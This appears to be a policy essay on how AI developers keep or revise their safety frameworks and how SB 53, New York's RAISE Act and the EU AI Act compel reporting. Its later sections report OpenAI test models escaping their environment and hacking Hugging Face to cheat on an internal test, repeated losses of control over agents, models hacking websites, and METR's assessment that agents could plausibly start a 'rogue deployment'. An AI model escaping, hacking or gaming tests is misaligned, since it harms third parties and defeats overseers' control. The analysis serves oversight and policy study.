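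The companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set.

The first promise is easy to check. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the British research group GovAI, Williams and Freund counted 12 companies with such frameworks in March 2026, including Anthropic. Even if all 12 are among the 20 signatories, at least eight signatories had published nothing comparable more than a year after the deadline, and they faced no penalty.

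The G7's Hiroshima process, which produced a code of conduct for AI developers in 2023, uses a common questionnaire. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the questionnaire and published the first answers, from about 20 organisations, in April 2025. The common format makes the answers easier to compare than the letters to the Brennan Center, but companies report on themselves and can decline to take part.

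### Anthropic's first policy

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It defined levels of dangerous ability and the protections each level required. The company would pause if a model was about to reach a level before the protections were ready.

In October 2024 Anthropic listed the ways it had broken its own safety policy in the first year, and Anthropic's policy page (2026) still includes the list. The company had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month limit. It had replaced some tests named in the policy without amending the policy. Some of its tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step. Tests in one area were not designed to show the safety margin the policy required.

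Anthropic judged that these lapses had added minimal risk, and then relaxed the rules. It extended the interval between tests from three months to six and replaced the fixed margin with informal estimates. A three-day delay is trivial, and the company reasonably argued that the shorter interval forced its teams to rush. But Anthropic set the new deadline itself after missing the old one.

In May 2025, Anthropic first released models under its stronger set of protections, known as ASL-3. The same month, it dropped sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that the ASL-3 security standard had to withstand. It argued that the danger at that level came mainly from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, and much less from a few employees stealing the model.

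The protections did go into place, however, and Anthropic credits the policy with pushing its departments to cooperate on them. That is plausible because a published rule tied the protections to a model's release, but nobody can observe what the company would have built without the policy.

### Version 3.0

In early February 2026 Anthropic said it was becoming difficult to rule out that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, could do the work of an entry-level AI researcher. The policy required an "affirmative case" for any model that crossed that threshold, meaning a written argument that the company had identified and reduced the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals. Anthropic decided that Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February, removed both the threshold and the commitment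 to write an affirmative case.

It also removed the language that implied a general promise to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) limits the promise to two situations. The first is when Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model able to automate AI research and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The second is when every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, in which case Anthropic will delay until it matches them. The old policy would eventually have required protection against theft by hackers working for a powerful state, but this became a recommendation for the whole industry.

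Anthropic's stated reason is that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. According to Williams and Freund, the company also argued that the old rules discouraged it from declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger very costly measures or a pause.

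Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but warmed to it. They worried that reporting an unacceptable risk and releasing the model anyway would cause less alarm than a pause, which is a credible signal of danger. They also feared that other companies would copy the retreat without copying the new reports. But they had never thought a pause likely. The old policy had an escape clause that applied if competitors did not take equivalent precautions, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep.

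The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz was harsher, arguing in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change left almost no meaningful commitments about which models Anthropic would release. His reason was that the company now promises to make a good argument and also decides what counts as one.

The new policy is shallower, in Downs and colleagues' sense, because it requires less of the company beyond what it would have done anyway. It is also hard to reconcile with what Anthropic had promised in Seoul about models whose risks it cannot contain. However, nobody had tested whether Anthropic would keep the old promise when it became expensive, and the company dropped it publicly and explained why.

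### The roadmap's first eight months

Version 3.0 requires Anthropic to publish two new kinds of document. The first is a roadmap of safety goals with target dates, which the company calls public goals rather than hard commitments. The table shows what happened to the goals that were no longer on the roadmap by 19 October 2026, drawn from Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) and its archive, *Previous goals* (2026).

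| Goal | First target date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Choose and start ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Two under way by 2 April |
| Write an internal report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March, with no follow-up goal |
| List and cost the parts of an extremely secure research environment | 15 May 2026 | Moved to 30 September, then "broadly achieved" |
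| Build a prototype that ties a model's outputs to its weights | 30 September 2026 | Built |
| Publish policy proposals for governments | 1 July 2026 | Logged as met on 8 July |
| Check training and behaviour against Claude's constitution, the document that describes how the model should behave | 1 October 2026 | Partly met, then retired |
| Beat outside participants at finding ways past the biological weapons filters | 1 January 2027 | Met on 6 October 2026 |

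The last goal is the best evidence of follow-through because Anthropic had set the test in advance. Its automated system had to do at least as well as the outsiders the company pays to find such weaknesses. In comparisons that Anthropic ran itself, the system beat the best human entry in 23 of 24 and tied the other. It took a day or two, while the human contest took weeks or months.

Other entries are less flattering. Ten days before the secure environment was due, Anthropic moved the date, saying that a broader security project needed the staff more. It admitted that it had tested its arguments about alignment (whether models behave as intended) less extensively than it had planned when it wrote the constitution goal. It had also stopped routinely checking its training data against the constitution, because the check had found nothing that existing reviews missed. It retired the constitution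 goal 18 days after the target date, which left alignment as the only one of the roadmap's four main areas without a dated goal.

Under its policy, Anthropic tries to avoid weakening a goal just because it cannot meet it, and it has logged some other reason for each change. Outsiders cannot tell whether those reasons are the real ones, but they can see every change because the archive keeps each goal's original wording and date. Companies whose emissions targets disappeared left no such record. A proposal on how governments can support independent evaluators is due on 15 December 2026, and two more security and monitoring goals are due on 1 January 2027.

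### The risk reports

The other new document is a risk report, due every three to six months, in which Anthropic says how dangerous it thinks its models are and why it is going ahead with them. The first came out in February 2026 and the second on 14 August, ten days before the six-month deadline if the period began when version 3.0 took effect.

Anthropic admitted in the August report that the filters that stop its models from helping to make biological weapons did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors test and rate the models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), about 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. The setting that disabled the filters also disabled the logging, so reviewing what the filters would have caught required going back to the raw transcripts.

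Anthropic then had one of its models search every message from the period. The search flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from the company's own teams and 378 from deliberate safety tests. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clear misuse. The company thought the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, but that other such gaps were more likely to exist than it had believed. Because the February report had overlooked these platforms, Anthropic revised its rating of the risk at that time from "very low" to "low".

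Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Model 2 is an internal model.

Mowshowitz, a critic who had doubted these reports, wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that he had been wrong, because Anthropic had revealed alarming facts that it did not have to disclose. Anthropic also lowered a grade it had earlier given itself, which it probably would not have done if it had wanted only the credit for reporting.

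It is harder to tell whether the reporting caused any of the repairs. The February report missed the problem with the filters, which were already off when it came out. Anthropic fixed it in April, four months before telling the public. In a separate incident that month, an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors had gained access to models they were not meant to use, including one of its most capable.

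Mowshowitz describes another case, in which Anthropic's models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times during one set of tests and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. This is the closest parallel in the AI record to the benchmarking Tomar found among factories, because trouble at one company led a rival to examine itself. However, the trigger was news of an incident rather than a scheduled report.

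### Outside reviewers

Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, writes in the company's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), a yearly self-assessment, that she would not expect anyone to take its progress "on faith". Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a model able to automate AI research and omits too much for a public reader to judge its conclusions. Since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its mission, has also been able to demand a review, but it had not done so by August.

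Anthropic has allowed outside review by METR, an American non-profit organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report, which concluded that the risk was very low. METR would probably have rejected that conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of evidence that had appeared since, including METR's own tests.

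The terms of access vary between reviews. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither. For its review of the section on automated research, METR also saw extensive non-public data. Anthropic could remove confidential information from that review, and METR could disclose whether it had done so.

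These terms are better than those of the old audits in Gujarat, but METR's access still depends on the company's continued goodwill, and the policy doesn't provide a regulator for METR to send its findings to.

### Who decides that a threshold has been crossed

A safety framework depends on someone recognising when stronger protections are due. Anthropic makes that decision and also writes the definitions, which it has revised several times since February.

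Anthropic's policy had a threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons that covered models that could "significantly help" attackers such as moderately resourced teams backed by experts. In May 2026 the company narrowed it to models that can replace the scarce human experts a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit. According to The Next Web, the August report acknowledged that Anthropic's models may give relevant attackers significant help, but concluded that they do not meet the new threshold. The company says the new wording follows the actual danger more closely. It may be right, but the change also removed a threshold its models might already have crossed.

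Anthropic has also reworded its threshold for automated AI research, in April and again in July. Under the July version, AI tools could speed up research dramatically without crossing the threshold if other factors slowed progress enough to keep the overall pace about the same. Anthropic reasons that such a pace might well continue without accelerating, whereas the threshold is meant to mark the start of runaway acceleration.

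METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Later that month the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had activated part of its safety framework, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish news summary.

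*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November the chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. Anthropic's policy page, last updated on 2 December, still listed July's version of the policy as the current one (Anthropic, 2026). The pause came nine months after the company dropped its general promise to pause, which had covered training as well as release.

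This sequence fits the idea that outside scrutiny produces action, but much else happened in the same weeks. On 18 November, critics led by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a statement about the risks Anthropic was taking. It now has more than 1,000 signatories, according to the center's own newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #86*). The next day, Anthropic sold shares to the public and raised more than $81 billion, a record. The size of the sale suggests that investors were not much deterred. Staff concerns or the company's own tests may have mattered more than outside scrutiny.

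### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks after Anthropic did, and Anthropic (2026) counts this as a success of its policy. Publication does seem to have spread the idea. But both companies had made their promises conditional before Anthropic openly did so. In April 2025 OpenAI said that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind warned in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the measures could depend on whether others took similar steps.

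Both companies have also published model reports late or not at all. In 2023 they promised the White House that they would publish a report with every significant new model. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025, describing the release as experimental, and published its first safety document on the model about three weeks later. OpenAI launched its research tool Deep Research in early February 2025 and published the safety report later that month. In April it released GPT-4.1 without one, saying the model was not at the frontier. In each case the company itself decided which releases the promise covered.

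An earlier OpenAI promise was easier to measure. In July 2023 the company pledged a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to a new team working on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It dissolved the team in May 2024, and Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the work, that the team had never received close to that share. OpenAI did not regularly publish how much computing power the team was getting, so outsiders learned of the shortfall only through insiders.

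The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the race to build superintelligent AI, gave the three companies similar grades in its December 2025 safety index, with a C+ for Anthropic and OpenAI and a C for Google DeepMind. OpenAI led in the study by Wang and colleagues, but that study covered only the White House commitments and only what companies had disclosed. Neither ranking involved inspecting a company's systems.

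Since then, METR has gained some access inside several companies. For its first Frontier Risk Report, described in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), it examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with non-public information such as how the companies used them. It concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people's knowledge. No single company could have published this finding about the whole group, because none had that access to the others.

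According to Williams and Freund, only Anthropic publishes regular reports on the overall risk from its models and its reasons for proceeding. More of its missed goals and failed safeguards are therefore public, which makes its record look worse in some ways than those of its rivals. Ranking the three companies by the number of faults they admit would penalize Anthropic for its openness, much as investors may have punished firms that admitted missing their emissions targets.

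### What employees can tell evaluators

Outside evaluators depend on what a company's employees are free to tell them. Anthropic promises in its policy not to use contracts to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns publicly, and to protect from retaliation anyone who reports a possible breach of the policy.

Suppose a company dismissed a safety researcher for giving confidential details to an evaluator. It might have good reasons, because a company needs some control over how staff share such information, even with an evaluator it has invited in. But colleagues might conclude that speaking openly is risky, and the company's later reports could then become less reliable even if they contained no false statements.

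Under these voluntary arrangements, METR has no judge to turn to, unlike the monitor in Cincinnati, who could go to one when police commanders withheld data. If a company restricted what its staff could say, METR could protest in public or stop working with it.

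## The laws that now require AI companies to report

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has forbidden AI developers to punish some employees for reporting that the company has broken the statute or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger to the public. These employees can report to a manager with power to investigate, a federal authority, or the state's attorney general, who can go to court. The law protects only people whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents, and it does not cover reports to outside evaluators such as METR. Other staff have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

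The statute also made several of the companies' voluntary practices mandatory, and New York and the European Union have adopted similar rules.

### What California requires

The enacted text, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces in a database of AI laws, applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The heaviest duties fall on developers that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each of these large developers must:

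- publish a safety framework, follow it, and review it at least once a year
- publish a report with each new model, summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets
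- report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury

The duty to follow the framework adds the most to what companies had already accepted, because it lets the state enforce a company's own promises. A large developer that ignores its framework, fails to file or misleads the public about its compliance risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty.

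The company still writes its own safety commitments. If it materially changes its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification, and neither needs an official's approval. The company also chooses which of its documents serves as the legally required framework. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. A company that does this would not necessarily break the law by breaking its voluntary policy, unless it misled the public about it.

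### Who gets to see the reports

Anyone can read the frameworks and release reports, but a company may redact trade secrets and security details if it explains the redactions. It must keep the unredacted version for five years.

The summaries about internal use are confidential. The Office of Emergency Services must limit access to staff with a specific need to know, and the summaries are exempt from California's public records law. Campaigners on AI therefore cannot quote them to legislators the way campaigners against torture can quote a UN committee's conclusions to their own parliament. The statute requires the office to review the incident reports that developers send, but it does not expressly require anyone in the state government to review the summaries.

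Members of the public can also report incidents through the state's online portal, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. But the office may ignore those reports, whereas the International Labour Organization's complaints committee asks governments to respond to unions' allegations.

From January 2027 the office must produce a yearly anonymised, combined report on the incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general must do the same for whistleblower reports. So few developers file that even an anonymous account could identify the company, which gives officials a reason to keep it vague. By contrast, the workplace safety regulator's press releases worked by naming one employer in one town.

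### New York and Europe

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the amended law as close to SB 53 in many respects. According to the law firm Davis Polk, developers will have to file disclosures, publish detailed risk documents and report safety incidents, and the largest will have to follow their own frameworks.

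New York differs most in who receives the reports. The state's Department of Financial Services gets broad power to write rules as well as enforce them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). It could use that power to make every company answer the same questions, as Germany did for human rights reports. Early drafts of California's SB 53 let the attorney general update the law's main definitions by regulation, but lawmakers removed that power, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* (2025). California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature each year.

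The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce those rules since August 2026. The Act describes the duties of developers of the riskiest models only in general terms, and the safety chapter of a code of practice fills in the detail. Signing the code is optional, but a company that doesn't sign has to show that it complies in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused.

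Under the safety chapter, a company sends the Commission's AI Office a report on a model's risks and safeguards around the time it releases the model. The company normally has independent evaluators test the model too, and it updates the report at least every six months for its most capable models.

| | California | New York, from January 2027 | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company measures | Risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, from one incident, against its own thresholds | Much the same | Four named risks (weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation), against its own thresholds |
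| Who reports | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Much the same | Developers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Who reads | The public, and the Office of Emergency Services | The public, and the Department of Financial Services | Mainly the AI Office |
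| Who verifies | No one routinely | The department can investigate and make rules | Outside evaluators in most cases, and the AI Office can test models itself |
| What failure costs | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The New York cap comes from Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The size of the maximum fine affects whether a company has a financial reason to comply. Suppose a safeguard costs $20 million and the company cares only about money. Even if California were certain to catch the company skipping the safeguard, each violation would cost it at most $1 million, so the attorney general would need to prove 20 violations for the fines to match the safeguard's cost. In Europe, a company with yearly revenue equivalent to $20 billion could be fined $600 million, so a 1 in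 30 chance of the full fine would match that cost on average.

That comparison assumes the Commission would impose fines near the limit. It has had the power to fine for only four months, which is too short to complete a serious case.

### How the audits dropped out

California twice came close to requiring verification. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required third-party audits and made developers liable for catastrophic harm, according to Lawfare. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that it was too sweeping and poorly matched to the pace of the technology. An early version of SB 53 would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030 to check whether they had substantially complied with their own safety protocols. The auditor would have sent the attorney general a summary. Lawmakers removed the audit requirement before passing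 the bill, according to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025).

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that this leaves the state to rely on media reports, tips from whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The group campaigns for stronger AI rules, but the text of the law supports this argument. SB 53 requires companies to disclose how far outsiders were involved in testing a model, but it doesn't require them to involve any.

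Sceptics of reporting would predict this shrinking of the bills, since they expect the parties that must report to accept only light duties. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) recalls in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI lobbied against even the final version. Anthropic endorsed it, the only leading developer to do so, according to Terms.Law (2026).

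There is also a respectable argument for starting with disclosure, which AEI defends as the right first step for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Ziosi and colleagues judge SB 53 by whether it produces evidence that will help governments write better rules later, rather than by whether it changes companies' conduct this year. Confidential reports could serve that aim if officials study them. But the legislature will write those rules, and the statute does not provide for sending it the summaries about internal use. The legislature will get the yearly anonymised reports on incidents and whistleblowers, and officials may also pass on individual incident or whistleblower reports.

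### The first alleged breach

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it the first to reach "high" cybersecurity risk on the company's own scale. Within days, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, California's new AI safety law. OpenAI disputed the claim (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

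OpenAI's framework required special safeguards for such models, meant to stop them from deceiving their developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project said the company had released GPT-5.3-Codex without these safeguards. OpenAI answered that it needed them only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone over long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex did not have it. The company conceded that its framework was ambiguous on this point, and said it had explained the intended meaning in the safety report published with the model.

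OpenAI also said that it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy. It relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement. The Midas Project replied that one of OpenAI's earlier, weaker models had already been the best in the world at completing tasks alone, so the company could not prove that the newer model lacked long-range autonomy.

The dispute shows how hard it would be to prove that a company had broken its own standard. OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it, chose the tests and graded the results. SB 53 excuses a misleading statement made reasonably and in good faith but has no such exception for failing to follow a framework, so an honest misreading would not automatically protect a company. A judge would still have to decide what the framework meant. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said that under SB 53 you must "basically just adopt a voluntary safety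 plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. It has not since announced any penalty under SB 53.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models broke out of a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. They were reportedly looking for information that would help them cheat on an internal test. According to California Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. OpenAI said it learned that it had lost control of the models only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

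The state nevertheless decided that the attack fell below SB 53's threshold for reporting, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The statute lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk does its harm, which means more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion of damage
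- a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe

A hack that injures nobody and does less than a billion dollars of damage can fit only the fourth description, and it is debatable whether this one did. Europe's code of practice sets a five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model, even if nobody is hurt.

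The other duties in SB 53 would not have revealed the danger either. A company must publish a report only when it makes a model available to others, and these models were still being tested. A warning would have belonged in the confidential summary about internal use, but nobody outside the company and the state can check whether OpenAI's summary contained one. The deadline for reporting an incident runs from its discovery, so it does not start until the company notices the incident.

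In August, OpenAI then asked California for stricter rules that would require companies to monitor new models during training and testing for incidents such as breaking into computer systems, and to strengthen security throughout development. One technology executive, Darren Kimura, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that smaller rivals might find such rules harder to afford. OpenAI may have wanted safer practice across the industry, an advantage over competitors, better relations with regulators, or some mixture of these.

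The company also said that Astra, a model it was developing, had reached a critical threshold for cyberattacks, and it paused some internal work on the model until it had better security. It said the new safeguards were expensive and caused long delays to its research. Safety frameworks are supposed to produce this kind of action, but the company acted within weeks of an attack that had become a public relations crisis, and the crisis alone may have been enough to make it act.

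### California goes to court

Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that Bonta opened an investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena around the start of October. Attorneys general from 15 states also demanded answers, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Bonta sued on 16 November.

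Bonta alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own policies, misled the public about its safeguards and, weeks before the attack, ignored signs that its agents had escaped. He also says that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents. He complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with only public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. No court has ruled on these allegations. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports that OpenAI told CNBC it had published a technical report and an independent one, notified the organisations affected and strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI objected that Bonta had singled it out for a problem every major developer has found.

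Bonta brought the claims under California's much older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, probably in part because SB 53 offers him only fines, whereas these laws let a judge order a company to change its conduct. He seeks only $2,500 per violation from each defendant, or $200,000 each if a court counted each of the 80 losses of control as one violation. A court might count differently, for instance by the number of people a statement misled, but the order probably matters more to the state than the money.

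The case gives some support to the view that reports need supervision. The figure of 80 came out after an official with legal powers began asking questions, and according to Bonta, even a subpoena got him only part of the answer. But the investigation started with the victim, Hugging Face, noticing the intrusion. As a technology company, it could tell what had happened to it, which other victims might not be able to do.

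### How far the earlier findings carry over

The benchmarking Tomar found among factories worked because a tonne of carbon dioxide is the same at every plant. The risk from an AI model has no such common unit. OpenAI rates GPT-5.3-Codex "high" for cybersecurity on its own scale, and a rival cannot convert that rating into the levels of its own framework. A manager who reads a competitor's report therefore cannot learn from it which model is more dangerous. Companies can still copy each other's methods, and Anthropic found some of its own failures after trouble at OpenAI.

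Mines and factories also had injuries and emissions to count every year, whereas SB 53 is aimed at events that kill more than 50 people or destroy a billion dollars' worth of property. A safeguard that cut the yearly chance of such an event from 2 per cent to 1 per cent would be very valuable, but its effect would usually not appear in the figures, because no such event would have happened with or without it. Counting near misses is the best available substitute, but the law's definition of an incident leaves many of them out.

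The tests themselves change quickly. An AI company tends to replace a test that has become too easy, and the new one may have no earlier results for comparison. If a company's model passes 20 per cent of one set of hacking tasks in the spring and its next model passes 60 per cent of a harder set in the autumn, nobody can tell from these figures how much the danger has grown. Britain's climate advisers faced a milder version of this problem when the government changed its plan, but they could recalculate the old forecast. AI companies could run the old and new tests on the same model and report both results, but none of the three laws expressly requires this.

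The small number of companies makes statistical evaluation nearly impossible but should make supervision easier. A regulator that oversees five developers can assign a team to each, which no pollution agency could do for thousands of boilers. Courts supervising compliance, as with Nova Scotia's schools and Cincinnati's police, have usually dealt with one defendant at a time.

Companies' freedom to rewrite their frameworks is a harder problem. The nearest precedent is the chemical industry's Responsible Care program, where certifying firms' management systems made no detectable difference to pollution. SB 53 likewise requires a company to follow its own system, not to make its models safe. The law could even make frameworks weaker, because a company can now lose money for breaking a strict promise but only has to publish an explanation to replace it with a vague one.

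There is no good evidence yet that fear of fines has led developers to weaken their commitments. Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause in February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, but it had already put its legal commitments in a different document, so fear of fines is a poor explanation for the change. The requirement to explain changes may also do some good. Firms could drop emissions targets from a questionnaire without comment, whereas a developer that weakens its framework has to say so and give a reason that critics can attack.

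### Proposals for closer supervision

Several states are moving towards outside checks on AI companies. Illinois already requires outside evaluators. In Massachusetts, Anthropic has backed a proposal to make leading developers hire independent evaluators of catastrophic risk, which the attorney general would enforce. Terms.Law describes this as part of a strategy in which each state requires more than the last. OpenAI prefers the states to converge on one standard. A single standard would be cheaper to follow and easier for companies to keep weak.

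California may return to the audits it dropped. Around the start of December, Bonta and a state senator introduced a bill that would slow AI development and impose what CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) calls "speed limits". State lawmakers also want independent safety auditors stationed inside the companies that build the most advanced models, according to PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026).

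An auditor on the premises could see models during testing, which is when the Hugging Face attack began. Much would depend on who chose and paid the auditor. Auditors in Gujarat became far more honest under rules that stopped plants from choosing or paying them. Facebook's assessor had regular access for years and reported that all was well. Europe's code has a similar weakness, because developers generally pick their own evaluators, although the AI Office can run its own tests. Ziosi and colleagues want California to build up the supply of capable evaluators. Several people who worked on their report have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI or the California office that receives the companies' filings, a sign of the shortage.

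California has already tried a binding agreement with a single company. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, Bonta was one of the officials who had to approve the plan. In return, the company signed an agreement with security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). Like the Bangladesh Accord, the agreement makes promises enforceable, but OpenAI's reviewers are internal, whereas the Accord sends its own engineers. The agreement did not prevent the Hugging Face hack about nine months later. It may have helped Bonta react quickly, since he said his office had been involved from the start.

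The lawsuit could lead to something much closer to a supervised order, with measures that SB 53 does not provide for. If Bonta wins an injunction, or OpenAI settles, a judge could require the company to file regular progress reports on how it contains its models, appoint a monitor to check those reports, and call executives to court when the monitor's account differs from the company's.

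## What governments have done with their AI pledges

Governments that now require reports from AI companies owe many reports themselves, and the public often cannot find them. In the United States, the Access to Congressionally Mandated Reports Act of 2022 was meant to fix this. It requires agencies to send the Government Publishing Office (GPO) a copy of any report they must by law send to Congress, and GPO puts the copy online. The copy is due 30 to 60 days after the original, with limited exceptions, according to GPO's *Congressionally Mandated Reports*.

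*Who is complying with the CMRA?*, a July 2026 evaluation by the Congressional Data Coalition, compares the reports that agencies owe Congress with those in the Government Publishing Office's repository. The Clerk of the House of Representatives lists 3,297 required reports. The repository, which began taking deposits in October 2023, held 1,057. The evaluators could match only 266 of the listed reports, about 8 per cent, to anything in the repository.

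The true share could be much higher, because the two records have no common reference number. Matching by legal citation placed only 22 per cent of the deposited reports. The evaluators then had a language model propose matches, which they checked against citations, wording and agency names, raising the figure to 62 per cent. Some of the rest probably belong to duties missing from the Clerk's list, which omits even the Education Department's yearly *Condition of Education*. The Act also doesn't cover every listed duty. It covers a report owed only to a committee if the statute behind it is recent enough, and it exempts several committees.

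Even so, for 266 to be half of the reports due, more than five in six of the listed duties would have to be exempt. The coalition tried strict and generous readings of the Act and found under each that most of the duties it covers had produced no deposit. This finding covers only publication, and Congress may have received many of the missing reports. The repository is also growing, with GPO counting more than 1,000 reports from 90 agencies in 2026, twice as many as 18 months earlier.

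### Promises that governments write for themselves

Governments in the Open Government Partnership, a voluntary group founded in 2011, choose their own commitments, as states do under the Paris Agreement. Each writes a two-year plan with promises such as publishing its budget or answering requests for information. The partnership's Independent Reporting Mechanism then judges progress from documents and interviews, so its reviews do not rely on self-reports alone.

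In *When More Is More*, published by the reviewing body itself, Vossler and Foti (2018) examined 792 commitments from 47 plans that ran from 2014 to 2016. Governments had completed 26 per cent of them after one year and 36 per cent after two. In the median country, the share rose from 11 to 27 per cent. The paper also reports a rise from 15 to 31 per cent, apparently an average across countries, so a fair estimate is that governments finished roughly a third of their commitments.

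Much less of this changed how governments behaved. Only 87 of the 792 commitments were specific, relevant to open government and ambitious enough to transform a policy area. Low ambition was by far the most common weakness in the others. Reviewers judged that 20 commitments had opened government to an outstanding degree. A government could also complete most of a commitment without achieving much, for instance by building a system for audits but not publishing any.

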